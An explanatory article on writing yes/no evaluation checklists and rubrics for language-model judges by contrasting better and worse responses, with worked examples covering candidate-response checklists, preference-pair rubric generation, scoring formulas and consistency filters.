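# Writing evaluation checklists by contrasting good and bad responses

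## What is an evaluation checklist, and what can contrasting responses add to it?

An evaluation checklist is a set of yes/no questions about a piece of text, usually a language model's response to a prompt. To evaluate a response to "Write a haiku about autumn", one can ask questions such as whether it has three lines and whether it is about autumn, then count the yeses. Researchers use these counts to compare models and as rewards for training them. A language model can both write and answer the questions, but choosing the right ones is harder. One method, contrastive generation, starts with responses of differing quality to the same prompt and turns the differences between the better and worse ones into questions.

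### Why a single verdict is a poor score

A program can check a model's answer to a sum against the correct answer, but it can't check a cover letter this way, because many different letters would do, a letter can go wrong in many ways, and readers disagree about which faults matter. Even experts disagree a good deal. In InFoBench, a dataset used in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), three specialists rated responses from 1 to 5, and the reported correlation for those ratings is 0.353 on the easier prompts and 0.519 on the harder ones.

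Human raters are also slow and expensive, so much of this work now goes to a judge, a language model that evaluates other models' responses. The judge usually gives one overall verdict, either by rating a response on a scale or by picking the better of two. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that this reduces a judgment with many parts to one coarse signal. For example, a score of 7 out of 10 does not show whether a response lost points for its facts or its tone.

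The verdict can be unstable as well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) showed two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same pairs of responses 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict for that pair. This was a stress test with closely matched responses, only 29 tasks, and small judge models that are now old. Stronger judges do better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, while the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

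### Several questions in place of one

A checklist splits the overall verdict into parts. The judge answers each question separately, and a formula combines the answers. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that brings many checklist methods under one roof, give the two usual formulas. The simpler is the pass rate:

pass rate = number of questions answered yes ÷ number of questions

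Some checklists also attach an importance weight to each question, a number from 0 to 100 for how much it should count. The weighted score is then:

weighted score = sum of the weights of the questions answered yes ÷ sum of all the weights

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes weighted checklist questions for a prompt about how dyspraxia affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. Suppose a model responds: "Dyspraxia is a disorder of coordination. It affects how people plan and carry out movements." A judge might answer these questions as follows.

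| Question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it explain how dyspraxia affects incident command? | 100 | no |
| Does the information flow logically? | 90 | yes |
| Does it cover several ways dyspraxia affects incident command? | 80 | no |
| Is it free of irrelevant information? | 75 | yes |
| Is it concise? | 75 | yes |

Three of the five answers are yes, so the pass rate is 60%. The satisfied weights add up to 240 and all the weights to 420, so the weighted score is 57%. The two figures are close because the weights are similar. If the three questions about flow, relevance and concision had weights of 20 each, the same response would score 60 out of 240, or 25%.

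Either way, 60% seems too high for a response that never discusses the fire service. Averaging can overrate a response that misses the main point. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "Canberra", with one criterion on correctness and two on style. A wrong answer with good style meets two criteria, while a bare "Canberra" meets only one. Viswanathan and colleagues use a stricter definition of a checklist, under which a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes. By that standard, the dyspraxia response fails. Averaging instead gives partial credit, which is useful for ranking two imperfect responses but misleading if read as a grade.

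Splitting the verdict into yes/no questions sometimes makes judges more reliable. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 12 judge models answer such questions, and report that average agreement between the judges rose by 0.45. Furuhashi and colleagues measured agreement with people and got a more mixed result. On a set of response pairs with human labels, using no checklist was the worst option for six of their eight judges. On the InFoBench ratings, however, a plain checklist was the worst option for half of the judges, worse even than no checklist. They also found that no single method of writing checklists was best across judges and tasks. Whether a checklist helps therefore depends a good deal on its questions.

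### Writing the questions from the prompt

The obvious way to get the questions is to have a language model write them from the prompt. This is called direct generation, and its best-known early example is TICK, which Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024). Direct generation remains a standard approach. *RubricArmor*, published in October 2026, still cites their work as an example of turning a query's requirements straight into a checklist.

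*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reprints a version of the TICK instructions, under which the model first analyses the prompt and then writes questions for which "yes" always means success. There should usually be two to eight questions, covering everything directly relevant and leaving out anything that is not clearly relevant. The criteria may be stated in the prompt or be generally sensible for that kind of task. The model should be precise and reuse the prompt's wording where appropriate.

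That last piece of advice keeps the questions from becoming vague, but it also points to the weakness of the method. Asked for a checklist for "Write a haiku about autumn", a model can produce "Is the response a haiku?" and "Is it about autumn?" Both questions are fair, but they only restate the prompt, so they add nothing for a judge that has already read it. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that this repetition can make a checklist less comprehensive and less objective. The instructions do invite criteria that the prompt leaves unstated, but the model has to predict what might go wrong without seeing a response.

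A checklist covers only the errors that its writer anticipated. *RubricArmor* describes two ways a bad response can pass a generated checklist. The list may omit an essential criterion, so that nobody checks for a particular factual error, or it may include the criterion but word it so loosely that an incorrect response satisfies it.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* offers a small piece of evidence that such lists can be too coarse. The study looked for cases in which a judge, GPT-4-Turbo, contradicted itself across three closely matched models, for instance by preferring the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. There were 68 such cases without a checklist and 64 with one. When the judge also reasoned step by step, there were 153 without a checklist and 177 with one. The paper suggests that the automatically written questions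 probably lacked the detail to capture subtle differences between responses. That explanation is a guess, and a difference of four cases is slight, but it fits the concern about coarse checklists, since two competent haiku about autumn would both pass the question "Is it about autumn?"

### Starting from responses that fail

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest defining requirements through failure instead. If a response fails because it leaves out part of what the instruction calls for, that part is a requirement. On this view, failed responses are a natural place to look for requirements.

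Suppose we have four responses to the haiku prompt from earlier. The first is decent. The second follows its poem with two paragraphs explaining the symbolism. The third has the right number of syllables but describes a beach in July. The fourth is about autumn but runs to six lines. The third and fourth lead to questions about subject and form, which direct generation would have produced anyway. The second suggests a new question, "Does the response consist of the poem alone?" A model reading only the prompt might never think of it, because the prompt doesn't mention commentary, but the commentary is easy to notice in an actual response.

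Contrastive generation is meant to produce discriminative criteria, meaning criteria that better responses satisfy more often than worse ones do. A question that every response passes may be correct, but it can't help a judge tell the responses apart.

One can generate the responses or take them from existing preference pairs. Generated responses, called candidate responses, typically come from weaker models so that some of them are bad. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, instructs a model to find the specific, concrete reasons why the chosen response is better. Whether criteria from either source are better than criteria written from the prompt alone has to be tested by experiment.

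### A loose sense of "counterfactual"

Zhou and Tan describe contrastive generation as "counterfactual reasoning". The phrase promises more than the method delivers.

In the study of causes, a counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For a response, that would mean changing a single property, such as whether it gives an example, and seeing whether its quality changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines an ideal counterfactual response similarly and calls it intractable to generate. It is hard to change only one property, since adding an example to a paragraph also makes it longer and perhaps friendlier.

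Researchers who want to come close to the ideal use controlled rewriting:

- In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model rewrites a response so as to alter one attribute while changing the others as little as possible.
- *RATE* (2024) uses instructions of the form "make the sentiment negative and change nothing else". It then has the model reverse the rewrite, because if only the sentiment had changed, the second rewrite should bring back the original score.
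- Yang and colleagues have a model edit a response minimally so that it violates one criterion, and then check that the edited version still meets all the other criteria on the list.

Contrastive generation, in the form Zhou and Tan describe, has no such control. It compares whole responses, which may come from different models. Suppose the better of two responses to the dyspraxia question names three difficulties a commander might face, but is also twice as long as the other, has headings and opens with a definition. Comparing the two reveals these four differences but cannot show which of them made the response better, so any of the four could become a question on the checklist.

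The conclusion that "a response without this would fail" is still counterfactual, but the evidence for it is a handful of actual responses that lacked several things at once. This makes the exercise closer to an observational study than to an experiment.

### Other ways of writing a checklist

Zhou and Tan sort the existing methods into five strategies. Two produce a separate checklist for each prompt, and three produce one checklist for a whole dataset.

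| Strategy | Where the questions come from | One checklist per |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A model reads the prompt, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes the questions in one step | prompt |
| Contrastive | A model compares good and bad responses to the prompt | prompt |
| Inductive | A model generalises from many observations, such as reviewers' comments | dataset |
| Deductive | A model breaks down dimensions of quality that experts have defined | dataset |
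| Interactive | A model draws questions from sessions in which people and models think aloud while evaluating | dataset |

TICK belongs in the first row and CheckEval in the fourth. Viswanathan and colleagues tried both a direct and a contrastive method, so their work appears in two rows.

The survey by Chen and colleagues divides the field differently, by where the criteria come from. One class comes from the requirements of the task, and the other from what models have produced. The second class includes rubrics designed to distinguish between candidate responses. (A rubric is a list of criteria in any form, so a checklist is one kind of rubric.) The survey still puts Viswanathan and colleagues in the first class, which makes sense because they want every question on a checklist to be entailed by the instruction, however the question was found. On their view, a weak haiku with two paragraphs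 of commentary can draw attention to a requirement, but the question about commentary belongs on the checklist only if the request for a haiku already implied that requirement.

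## How is a checklist written from candidate responses of varying quality?

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues have several small language models answer a prompt. A larger model then turns the faults in those answers into a checklist of yes/no questions, each with an importance weight. They used this method to write checklists for 130,000 prompts.

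### Four small models and one large one

The small models all belong to the Qwen2.5 family and differ mainly in size, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models in a family usually write better answers, so the four answers to a prompt should range from poor to fairly good.

The answers then go to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family with 72 billion parameters, which is asked to write a checklist of "all their possible failure modes". AutoChecklist's *Supported Pipelines* documentation page gives the scale for the weights: 100 is for a critical requirement, 75 for an important quality factor, 50 for a sign of a good response, 25 for preference or style, and anything lower for something that is nice to have.

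The method uses model size as a proxy for quality and never grades the four answers. Size can be a poor guide for a single prompt. Even the smallest model may do well on "make a sentence with 'dense'", one of the real prompts, while the 7-billion-parameter model may misread some other request. The large model writing the checklist therefore has to judge which answers failed and why. If it mistakes a good feature for a fault, that mistake can end up in a checklist question.

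The word "possible" also lets the large model list a fault that none of the four answers has, so a question need not come from a difference between them. When all four answers succeed, the model has no failures to describe and has to rely on the prompt, much as in direct generation.

### A worked example

In this invented example, four models of increasing size answer the same user request: "Write a note to warn my downstairs neighbour about my party on Saturday. Tell them that the music stops at 11 pm, stay under 40 words and don't apologise." The request has three constraints, on the time, the length and the apology.

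| Candidate | Response | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party on Saturday! Everyone is welcome. Bring your friends and something to drink! | It is an invitation, and it leaves out the time |
| 2 | Dear neighbour, I am having a party on Saturday. The music will stop at 11 pm. I am very sorry for the noise and apologise for any inconvenience. | It apologises twice |
| 3 | Hello! This is a friendly note from upstairs. I'm having a party on Saturday, and there will be music, conversation and a fair number of people on the stairs. The music will stop at 11 pm. I hope that you have a wonderful and restful weekend. | It has 46 words |
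| 4 | Hi, I'm having a party on Saturday, so it may be loud. The music will stop at 11 pm. Thanks, (your name) | It contains a blank for the user to fill in |

The large model receives the prompt and the four responses, but not the right-hand column, which it has to work out. It might then write this checklist:

| Question | Weight | Candidate that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the note give 11 pm as the time the music stops? | 100 | 1 |
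| Is the note free of apologies? | 100 | 2 |
| Is the note under 40 words? | 100 | 3 |
| Is the note a warning rather than an invitation? | 75 | 1 |
| Can the user send the note without filling anything in? | 25 | 4 |

A model could have written the first four questions from the prompt alone. The fifth is harder to think of in advance, though the problem is common in letters written by chatbots. This question has a low weight because the user can add a name in a few seconds.

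Now suppose we want to score two new responses:

- Response A: "Hi, I'm having a party on Saturday. It will be noisy, but the music will stop at 11 pm. Sorry in advance! From your upstairs neighbour."
- Response B: "Hi, my party on Saturday will be noisy, but the music will stop at 11 pm. Best wishes, (name)"

Response A fails only the question about apologies, and response B fails only the question about blanks, so both pass four of the five questions, or 80%. The weights add up to 400. Response A scores 300, or 75%, and response B scores 375, or 94%. Response B's much higher weighted score seems right, because response A does something the user explicitly ruled out. Both responses fail under the strict definition, which requires a yes to every question.

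The size of that gap depends on the fifth question's low weight. If the large model had given that question a weight of 75, the scores would be 78% and 83%. This may be closer to what happens in practice, since the three checklists that Viswanathan and colleagues print contain nine weights, all 75 or higher.

### Requirements for a good checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues want a checklist to be comprehensive, natural, objective and atomic. Their reasons for the first two come from their strict definition.

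A comprehensive checklist covers most of the relevant aspects of quality. With a less comprehensive one, a bad response could get a yes to every question and count as acceptable. For example, if the party checklist had no question about apologies, a note with 30 words of excessive apology could get full marks.

A natural checklist contains only questions that the instruction entails. Otherwise, a good response could fail because it lacks something the user never wanted. In the example, candidates 2, 3 and 4 open with a greeting and candidate 1 doesn't. A model comparing them might add "Does the note open with a greeting?", and a good note without one would then fail.

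It is hard to satisfy both requirements fully, because a longer checklist is less likely to miss a fault but more likely to include a demand the user didn't make. The question about blanks is a borderline case. A blank is arguably reasonable because the user didn't give a name, but a note can also do without a name, as response A does.

Checklist questions are easier to answer correctly when they are objective, meaning suited to automatic checking, and atomic, meaning limited to a single aspect of quality. "Is the note under 40 words?" meets both criteria. "Is the note short and friendly?" is not objective, because people disagree about what is friendly. It is also not atomic, because it covers both length and tone, so it has no clear answer for a curt ten-word note.

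Viswanathan and colleagues care whether the answers are correct because they use them as rewards in training. They cite earlier work which found that false positives, where a yes should have been a no, often do more harm there than false negatives. The likely reason is that a false positive rewards a model for a fault, which it may then repeat, whereas a false negative withholds a reward the model had earned.

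The published checklists don't always meet these standards. For a prompt requesting a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", the checklist includes the question of whether the text is "an accurate and complete translation". A translation can be accurate but leave out half the sentence, so this question isn't atomic. The dyspraxia checklist from the previous section includes the question of whether the response is concise, which the user didn't request and two careful judges could disagree about. The four requirements are better seen as aims, and Viswanathan and colleagues also use them to compare this method with direct generation.

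### WildChecklists

The 130,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between AI models and people around the world. Viswanathan and colleagues left out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. They call the resulting prompts and checklists WildChecklists. If each small model answers each prompt once, the dataset requires 520,000 candidate responses, which would cost far more to generate with large models.

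The number of questions varies with the prompt. The prompt asking for a sentence with "dense" has just two questions, on whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent and grammatical sentence (weight 75). The dyspraxia prompt has five. For training, Viswanathan and colleagues also add one fixed question to every checklist.

Language models struggle with questions about exact properties of a text, such as whether it contains the letter R at least three times, but code handles them easily. A language model therefore wrote a short Python function for any checklist question that code could answer exactly.

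The instructions for this task are very cautious. They allow code only for matters of syntax or format, and they tell the model that the safest course is to "defer to human expert" 95% of the time. (The expert is another language model.) One example is a plan for a history course with two mid-term exams and a final exam. A response could describe those exams in many ways, so the model should not write a program to look for them. Another question asks whether a text contains any Arabic, which a program can check by looking for Arabic characters.

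In the party example, a program could count the words. A judge should check for the apology, because a search for "sorry" would miss "please forgive the noise" and wrongly count "I'm not sorry" as an apology.

Even an exact check can be too easy to pass. One response to the Spanish translation prompt was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program gave it full marks, while the judge model gave it 0 out of 100. The judge's score was clearly right, which is a good reason not to rely only on the questions that are easiest to automate.

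### Is there also a good answer to compare with?

Viswanathan and colleagues describe the large model's input as the prompt and the candidate responses. But there is good evidence that they also gave it a reference response, which it could use as an example of a good answer.

Viswanathan and colleagues seem to have used a ground-truth response to write the WildChat checklists. Part of the evidence is a footnote about a separate experiment on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs. In it, they say that they wrote the RewardBench checklists, unlike the WildChat ones, without any "ground truth" or output from other models. They also say that ground-truth responses came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct unless they state otherwise.

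The AutoChecklist software supports the same conclusion. Zhou and Tan based their versions of published methods on the original papers and code, and their main version of this method requires a reference. The conclusion is still an inference, because the paper includes the prompts for grading responses and for writing programs but not the one for writing checklists.

If that is correct, the reference probably came from the same model that wrote the checklist. The large model would then have been comparing the small models' answers with its own, so the term "ground truth" would overstate how reliable the reference is.

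A reference partly makes up for the missing quality labels by giving the large model at least one answer to treat as good. It can also lead to useful questions about faults that all the candidates share, but some of the questions it leads to are unnatural. Suppose the reference for the party note ended with "Knock if it gets too loud". None of the four candidates offers the neighbour a way to complain, so comparing them with one another would be unlikely to suggest a question about it. But the user didn't ask for such an offer, and a checklist that required one would fail responses A and B for no good reason.

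### How AutoChecklist implements the method

AutoChecklist has two variants of the method, one with a reference and one without. Both start with candidate responses, which users can supply themselves. Users can also name several models to write one response each, which AutoChecklist's *Generators* calls "paper-faithful", or take the simpler option of having a single model write them all, four by default.

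The software's two automatic options use different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The temperature is 0.7 when several models each write one answer, and 0.9 when one model writes them all, because randomness is then the only source of variety. Four answers from one model may well be about equally good, which gives the checklist model less to contrast, and they can't be roughly ranked by model size.

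AutoChecklist then assembles the input for the checklist model. It labels the answers "Candidate 1", "Candidate 2" and so on, without indicating which model wrote them or how good they are. If the user has chosen the variant that uses a reference but hasn't supplied one, the program stops with an error.

The code also limits each automatically written candidate to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a long essay may break off mid-sentence. The checklist model could treat this as a fault in the writing and add a question about whether the essay is complete, even though the token limit caused the cutoff.

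The model that writes the checklist runs at temperature 0, which makes its output as predictable as possible. The final checklist can have up to seven questions. If the model writes more, the code keeps the first seven regardless of their weights, so it would drop a critical question in eighth place even if an earlier one covered a minor point of style.

AutoChecklist also scores responses more simply than Viswanathan and colleagues do. Their judge scores a response from 0 to 100 on each question, whereas AutoChecklist's judge answers yes or no before the weights are applied, as in the party example. AutoChecklist also leaves out the Python programs, so a judge model has to count the words in a note itself. Zhou and Tan changed some of the original prompts to make them more general. AutoChecklist is therefore a close variant of the original method, and its results could differ from the original's.

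### Merging, filtering and testing the questions

The large model's questions may overlap, be vague, or be impossible for a judge to apply. Zhou and Tan provide four optional tools, called refiners, to clean up a checklist. The two candidate-based variants don't run any of them by default, but users can add them.

The Deduplicator merges questions that mean the same thing. It represents each question as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and groups questions whose embeddings are similar. A language model then merges each group. In the pipeline that builds checklists from reviewers' comments, AutoChecklist sets the similarity threshold for grouping at 0.85.

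Duplicate questions change the score. Suppose the party checklist also contained "Does the note respect the word limit?" with a weight of 100. The score of a note whose only fault was its length would drop from 300 out of 400 (75%) to 300 out of 500 (60%), because the note would lose points twice for the same fault.

A second refiner, the Tagger, removes questions that don't apply to the responses or aren't specific enough. For example, it would likely remove "Is the note good?" because that question leaves the judge to decide what makes a note good.

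The UnitTester checks whether a language model can apply a question. It requires sample responses that a judge has already scored, so it can't run on a new checklist. This is a small obstacle when one checklist serves a whole dataset, because there are plenty of responses to score. When each prompt has its own checklist, someone has to find several responses to that prompt. The candidates are an obvious source because they already exist, but the candidate-based variants don't use them this way.

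Finally, the Selector chooses a varied subset of the questions using beam search, which builds several promising selections in parallel and keeps the best. In the pipeline for reviewers' comments, this step runs only when more than 20 questions remain. A candidate-based checklist has at most seven questions, so it would rarely need this step.

None of these tools is designed to check whether a question separates good responses from bad ones. "Does the note mention Saturday?" is specific, easy to apply, and different from everything else on the party checklist, so it would probably survive all four refiners. Yet every candidate passes it, including the one that invites the neighbour to bring friends.

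## What changes when labelled preference pairs are already available?

A model that writes a checklist from candidate responses has to judge which of them are good. A labelled preference pair already identifies the better response, and it removes the need to generate candidates. In Zhou and Tan's AutoChecklist, if the user supplies preference pairs, the software skips generating candidates and derives its questions by contrasting the chosen response with the rejected one.

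### Cheaper, but with borrowed labels

Building WildChecklists from existing preference pairs would have avoided generating about 520,000 candidate responses. But most prompts don't come with a pair, so this works only where someone has already collected and labelled the responses.

The label also shows which response someone preferred. Suppose one answer to a medical question ends by recommending a visit to the doctor and the other doesn't. Without a label, a model has to infer whether the recommendation is sensible caution or padding. The label provides some evidence, but the recommendation may have had nothing to do with the preference.

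Labels can also be wrong or biased, and a model that has to explain a label will usually find an explanation. The prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) marks response A as preferred and requests two to six criteria that A satisfies "strictly more than B". The model therefore can't reply that B is better. If the rater picked A only because it was longer, the model must either find some other merit in A or write a criterion that rewards length.

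*MatrixReward* (2026) uses the labels more cautiously. It gives the model four answers in order of quality, with instructions to treat the ranking "as guidance, not ground truth" and not to reward verbosity by itself. The model can then disregard a label that looks wrong, but it may also disregard one that is right, which loses part of the advantage of having labels.

### Where the pairs come from

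The dataset in *OpenRubrics* combines many public collections of prompts and responses, so its labels have several origins.

| Source of the prompts | How a response becomes "chosen" |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, a large preference dataset | Human annotators prefer it |
| UltraFeedback, a collection of scored responses | It has the highest score for its prompt, and the lowest-scoring response becomes "rejected" |
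| Instructions that a program can verify | It passes every check |
| MegaScience and Medical-o1, on science and medical diagnosis | Two reward models rank it best, and the response they rank worst becomes "rejected" |

The last row differs from the others because MegaScience and Medical-o1 had no preference pairs. The OpenRubrics team had to generate responses with several small models, then rank them with the two reward models, which are trained to give responses scores that predict people's preferences. The labels for these prompts therefore depend on how those two models score responses. If they give higher scores to diagnoses that sound confident, the medical rubrics may favour such diagnoses too.

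*OpenRubrics* refers to "the original human label" when it describes its quality filter, but that term is inaccurate for this part of the data. The filter is also slightly circular here, because the paper offers rubrics as an improvement on reward models that give only a score.

If each pair consists of the best and worst responses, as with UltraFeedback, the labels should be fairly reliable, because a small scoring error is unlikely to swap the two. But responses so far apart probably differ in many ways, which gives the model writing the rubric more chances to pick a difference that doesn't matter.

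### Contrastive Rubric Generation

*OpenRubrics* uses a method called Contrastive Rubric Generation. GPT-4.1-Mini receives a prompt and its two labelled responses and writes two types of criteria. Hard rules are explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. Principles are general qualities of a good response, such as sound reasoning, whether or not the prompt mentions them.

Consider an invented example. A user writes: "In under 50 words, tell a new cook how to store leftover rice."

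- Chosen: "Cool the rice quickly and put it in the fridge within an hour. Eat it within a day. Don't leave it out, because bacteria can survive cooking and multiply in warm rice."
- Rejected: "Great question! Leave the rice in the pot overnight with the lid on. Reheat it until it steams the next day, and it will be perfectly safe."

The model first extracts the hard rules from the prompt. Here, the response must have fewer than 50 words and explain how to store leftover rice.

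It then lists the specific reasons why the chosen response is better. At this point it may mention rice, fridges and bacteria.

Finally, it must turn each of these observations into a principle that would apply to any topic. The instructions call this "mandatory abstraction" and declare any criterion invalid if it refers to concrete facts, names, events or topics. Their own example is the observation that a response correctly described Zeus as a myth, which is acceptable as a temporary note but not in the finished rubric. For the rice prompt, the result might look like this:

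| Observation | Principle |
|---|---|
| The chosen response has the rice in the fridge within an hour, and the rejected one leaves it out overnight | The response gives accurate and safe advice |
| Only the chosen response explains that bacteria multiply in warm rice | The response gives reasons for its advice |
| Only the rejected response opens with "Great question!" | The response keeps to the point |

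Both responses are under 50 words, so the hard rule about length can't separate them. Contrastive Rubric Generation includes it anyway, which makes sense if the rubric will be used to judge future responses, since one of them might run to 200 words. *QUBRIC* (2026) also tells its model that content common to both responses is probably essential and should become a critical criterion. The instruction in *Support Vector Rubrics* would exclude both the length rule and the common content, because it requires the preferred response to do strictly better on every criterion. The resulting rubric explains that one preference more precisely but is less useful as a checklist for other purposes.

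The division into hard rules and principles matters again when a judge compares two responses. The judge in *OpenRubrics* first chooses a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion it can check objectively. For a test prompt requesting a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, the judge chose the paragraph limit. It then preferred the response that met the limit, even though it rated the other as more vivid.

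The division between hard rules and principles is a little inconsistent. The rubric for that prompt also labels "uses strong imagery and creative language" a hard rule. The user asked for strong imagery, so the requirement is explicit, but checking it involves opinion. For a prompt about whether capturing carbon from the air is a significant financial venture, the paper prints two rubrics. One lists answering that question as a principle, and the other lists it as a hard rule.

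### Ranked lists

*OpenRubrics* also has a version for ranked lists. The model receives several responses, ordered from most to least preferred. It compares each response with the next one down, and the top responses with the rest. It then turns its observations into principles as before.

A ranked list of responses can correct some of the mistakes people make when comparing only a pair. Nobody can tell from the two rice responses whether "Great question!" contributed to the rejection. If the best of four responses also began that way, the opening would be a poor explanation for the ranking. A list doesn't help when an incidental difference matches the whole ranking, for instance when each response is longer than the one below it.

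Another option is to compare pairs from different prompts. *SibylSense* (2026) includes a baseline prompt in which the model looks for differences that recur across several pairs and turns them into one rubric for similar tasks. A difference found in most of the pairs is less likely to be due to chance. However, a rubric for many prompts can't contain facts specific to any one of them, so this approach needs abstraction even more than Contrastive Rubric Generation does.

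### The consistency filter

Some of the resulting rubrics are bad. They may be too vague to favour either response, or they may even favour the rejected one. The team behind *OpenRubrics* therefore gives each rubric to a judge, together with the responses, and checks whether the judge's choices match the labels. The paper calls this preference-label consistency:

consistency = number of pairs for which the judge picks the response labelled as better ÷ number of pairs

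The consistency threshold is 50%. For example, three ranked responses give three pairs. The rubric is kept if the judge picks the better response in two of them (67% consistency) and discarded if it does so in only one (33%).

With a single preference pair, the consistency can only be 0 or 1, so the threshold has no effect and the filter only checks whether the judge got that pair right. The model also wrote the rubric from that pair, so the filter doesn't test the rubric on new responses.

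This test is lenient, because a judge that guessed at random would let half of all rubrics through. With three pairs and independent guesses, it would still let half through, because two or three correct guesses are as likely as none or one. Adding pairs therefore doesn't make the filter stricter for a guessing judge unless the threshold also rises.

Passing the filter is weak evidence that a criterion is right, because the judge can often pick the better response without a rubric. The judge for the dataset was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and *OpenRubrics* reports that without any rubric it was right 64.9% of the time on average across the paper's benchmarks. If it did equally well on the pairs in the dataset, a rubric that it completely ignored would pass about two times in three.

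The filter is still useful because it removes rubrics that lead the judge to choose the rejected response, and it may catch some labelling errors. If a rater had mistakenly preferred the response with unsafe advice about rice left out overnight, a rubric that still required safe advice would lead the judge to choose the other response, and the filter would drop the rubric. But the filter also drops good rubrics when the judge misapplies them. This probably happens most often with difficult pairs, which would leave the dataset with too many easy ones.

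A rubric also passes or fails as a whole. One useful criterion can carry six idle ones through the filter.

### Diagnosing the responses first

In *CDRRM*, a separate project that takes its pairs from the OpenRubrics data, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) mainly criticise the idle criteria. They argue that a model falls back on generic criteria when asked to compare two responses and write a rubric in one step. They split the comparison and the rubric writing into separate steps and use a large model, Qwen3-235B, for both.

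The model first diagnoses each response on its own. It has eight possible dimensions, including factual accuracy, format and completeness, and uses only those relevant to the prompt. For each finding, it records:

- whether the response passes, partly passes or fails, and how serious the fault is on a scale from 0 to 3
- a claim that someone could verify, such as "missing X" rather than "lower quality"
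- a passage from the response as evidence
- the part of the user's instruction to which the finding relates.

For the rejected rice response, the model might record a severe failure of factual accuracy and quote "Leave the rice in the pot overnight". It should not record "Great question!" as a fault, because the user said nothing about openings and the instructions forbid adding requirements. This rule gives some protection against treating accidental differences between responses as faults, and no comparable rule appears in Contrastive Rubric Generation.

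Quoting evidence doesn't guarantee that a finding is correct, though. The instructions include a sample diagnosis of a short text about Python, which gives the text's length as "approximately 150 characters", over a limit of 100. The text does break the limit, but it has more than 450 characters.

In the second part, the model receives both diagnoses and writes as few rules as it needs to tell the responses apart. Each rule requires or forbids something in a response, and a judge must be able to apply it to one response at a time. The model might turn the rice diagnoses into a single rule: "The response must not recommend storing cooked food at room temperature." If such rules can't fully distinguish the responses, the model may add principles.

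The instructions for this part also tell the model to use only the diagnoses and not to assume that either response is better because of its label. But the output form it fills in contains the entry "expected winner: A", which effectively gives it the answer.

Liu and colleagues then apply the same kind of filter as before, with one prediction on the original pair. They needed only 3,000 pairs to train a model to write rubrics in this style, and they report that judges do worse without the diagnosis. The method does not correct the labels, so any errors in the OpenRubrics data remain.

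### How many criteria does a rubric need?

Liu and colleagues found that most rubrics in existing datasets contain at least seven criteria. To support their case for short rubrics, they randomly deleted criteria from the training data, retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy on a validation set.

| Training data | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.65% | |
| "Del 0" | 95.70% | +0.05 |
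| "Del 1" | 95.23% | −0.42 |
| "Del 2" | 95.37% | −0.28 |

The largest change from deleting criteria was 0.42 percentage points, so Liu and colleagues conclude that many of the criteria are redundant. How many they deleted is not entirely clear, because they write that it was one to three per rubric, but the columns run from 0 to 2.

The result suggests that no single criterion matters much on average. This is unsurprising, because a rubric with seven criteria still has at least four after losing one to three, and random deletion often leaves in place the criterion that decides the case. The model that lost more criteria under the paper's labels did slightly better than the one that lost fewer, which looks like noise.

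The reward model is about 95% accurate, so it may recognise the better response in most of these pairs without much help from a rubric. If so, deleting criteria would make little difference even if they were all excellent. A stricter test would delete all but one criterion, or the whole rubric, and measure how far accuracy fell. Without that comparison, the existing test supports trimming a long rubric a little, but it doesn't show that two rules are enough.

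### Should the rubric writer receive the responses?

Researchers have labelled pairs when they build a dataset, but not later, when someone wants to know which of two new responses is better. Both projects therefore train a smaller model to write rubrics without seeing labels, but the two models take different inputs.

The rubric writer in *OpenRubrics* is trained on rubrics derived from preference pairs, but its input is only the prompt. The October 2025 text of the paper is inconsistent about this. One formula also includes both responses as input, but the training formula and the input template contain only the prompt.

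The rubric writer in CDRRM receives the prompt x and both responses, A and B, but no label showing which is better, and it produces the rubric R = g(x, A, B). It receives the same three inputs during training.

With the prompt-only design, one rubric can serve every response to a prompt, so it can be stored and reused. *OpenRubrics* reports that its full system, Rubric-RM, took 131 seconds to write rubrics and judge responses for 100 prompts, and storing the rubrics would save the writing time on later runs. The pair-conditioned design needs a new rubric for each new pair. Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 rubrics, so four responses need six and ten need 45.

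A prompt-only rubric can also score a single response, since nothing in it requires a second one. Rubric-RM doesn't use it this way, as its judge always picks the better of two responses. AutoChecklist does score single responses, using two versions of Contrastive Rubric Generation, one for pairs and one for ranked lists. Both turn the criteria into yes/no questions and score a response by its pass rate. They need a labelled pair or list for each prompt, whereas a trained rubric writer doesn't.

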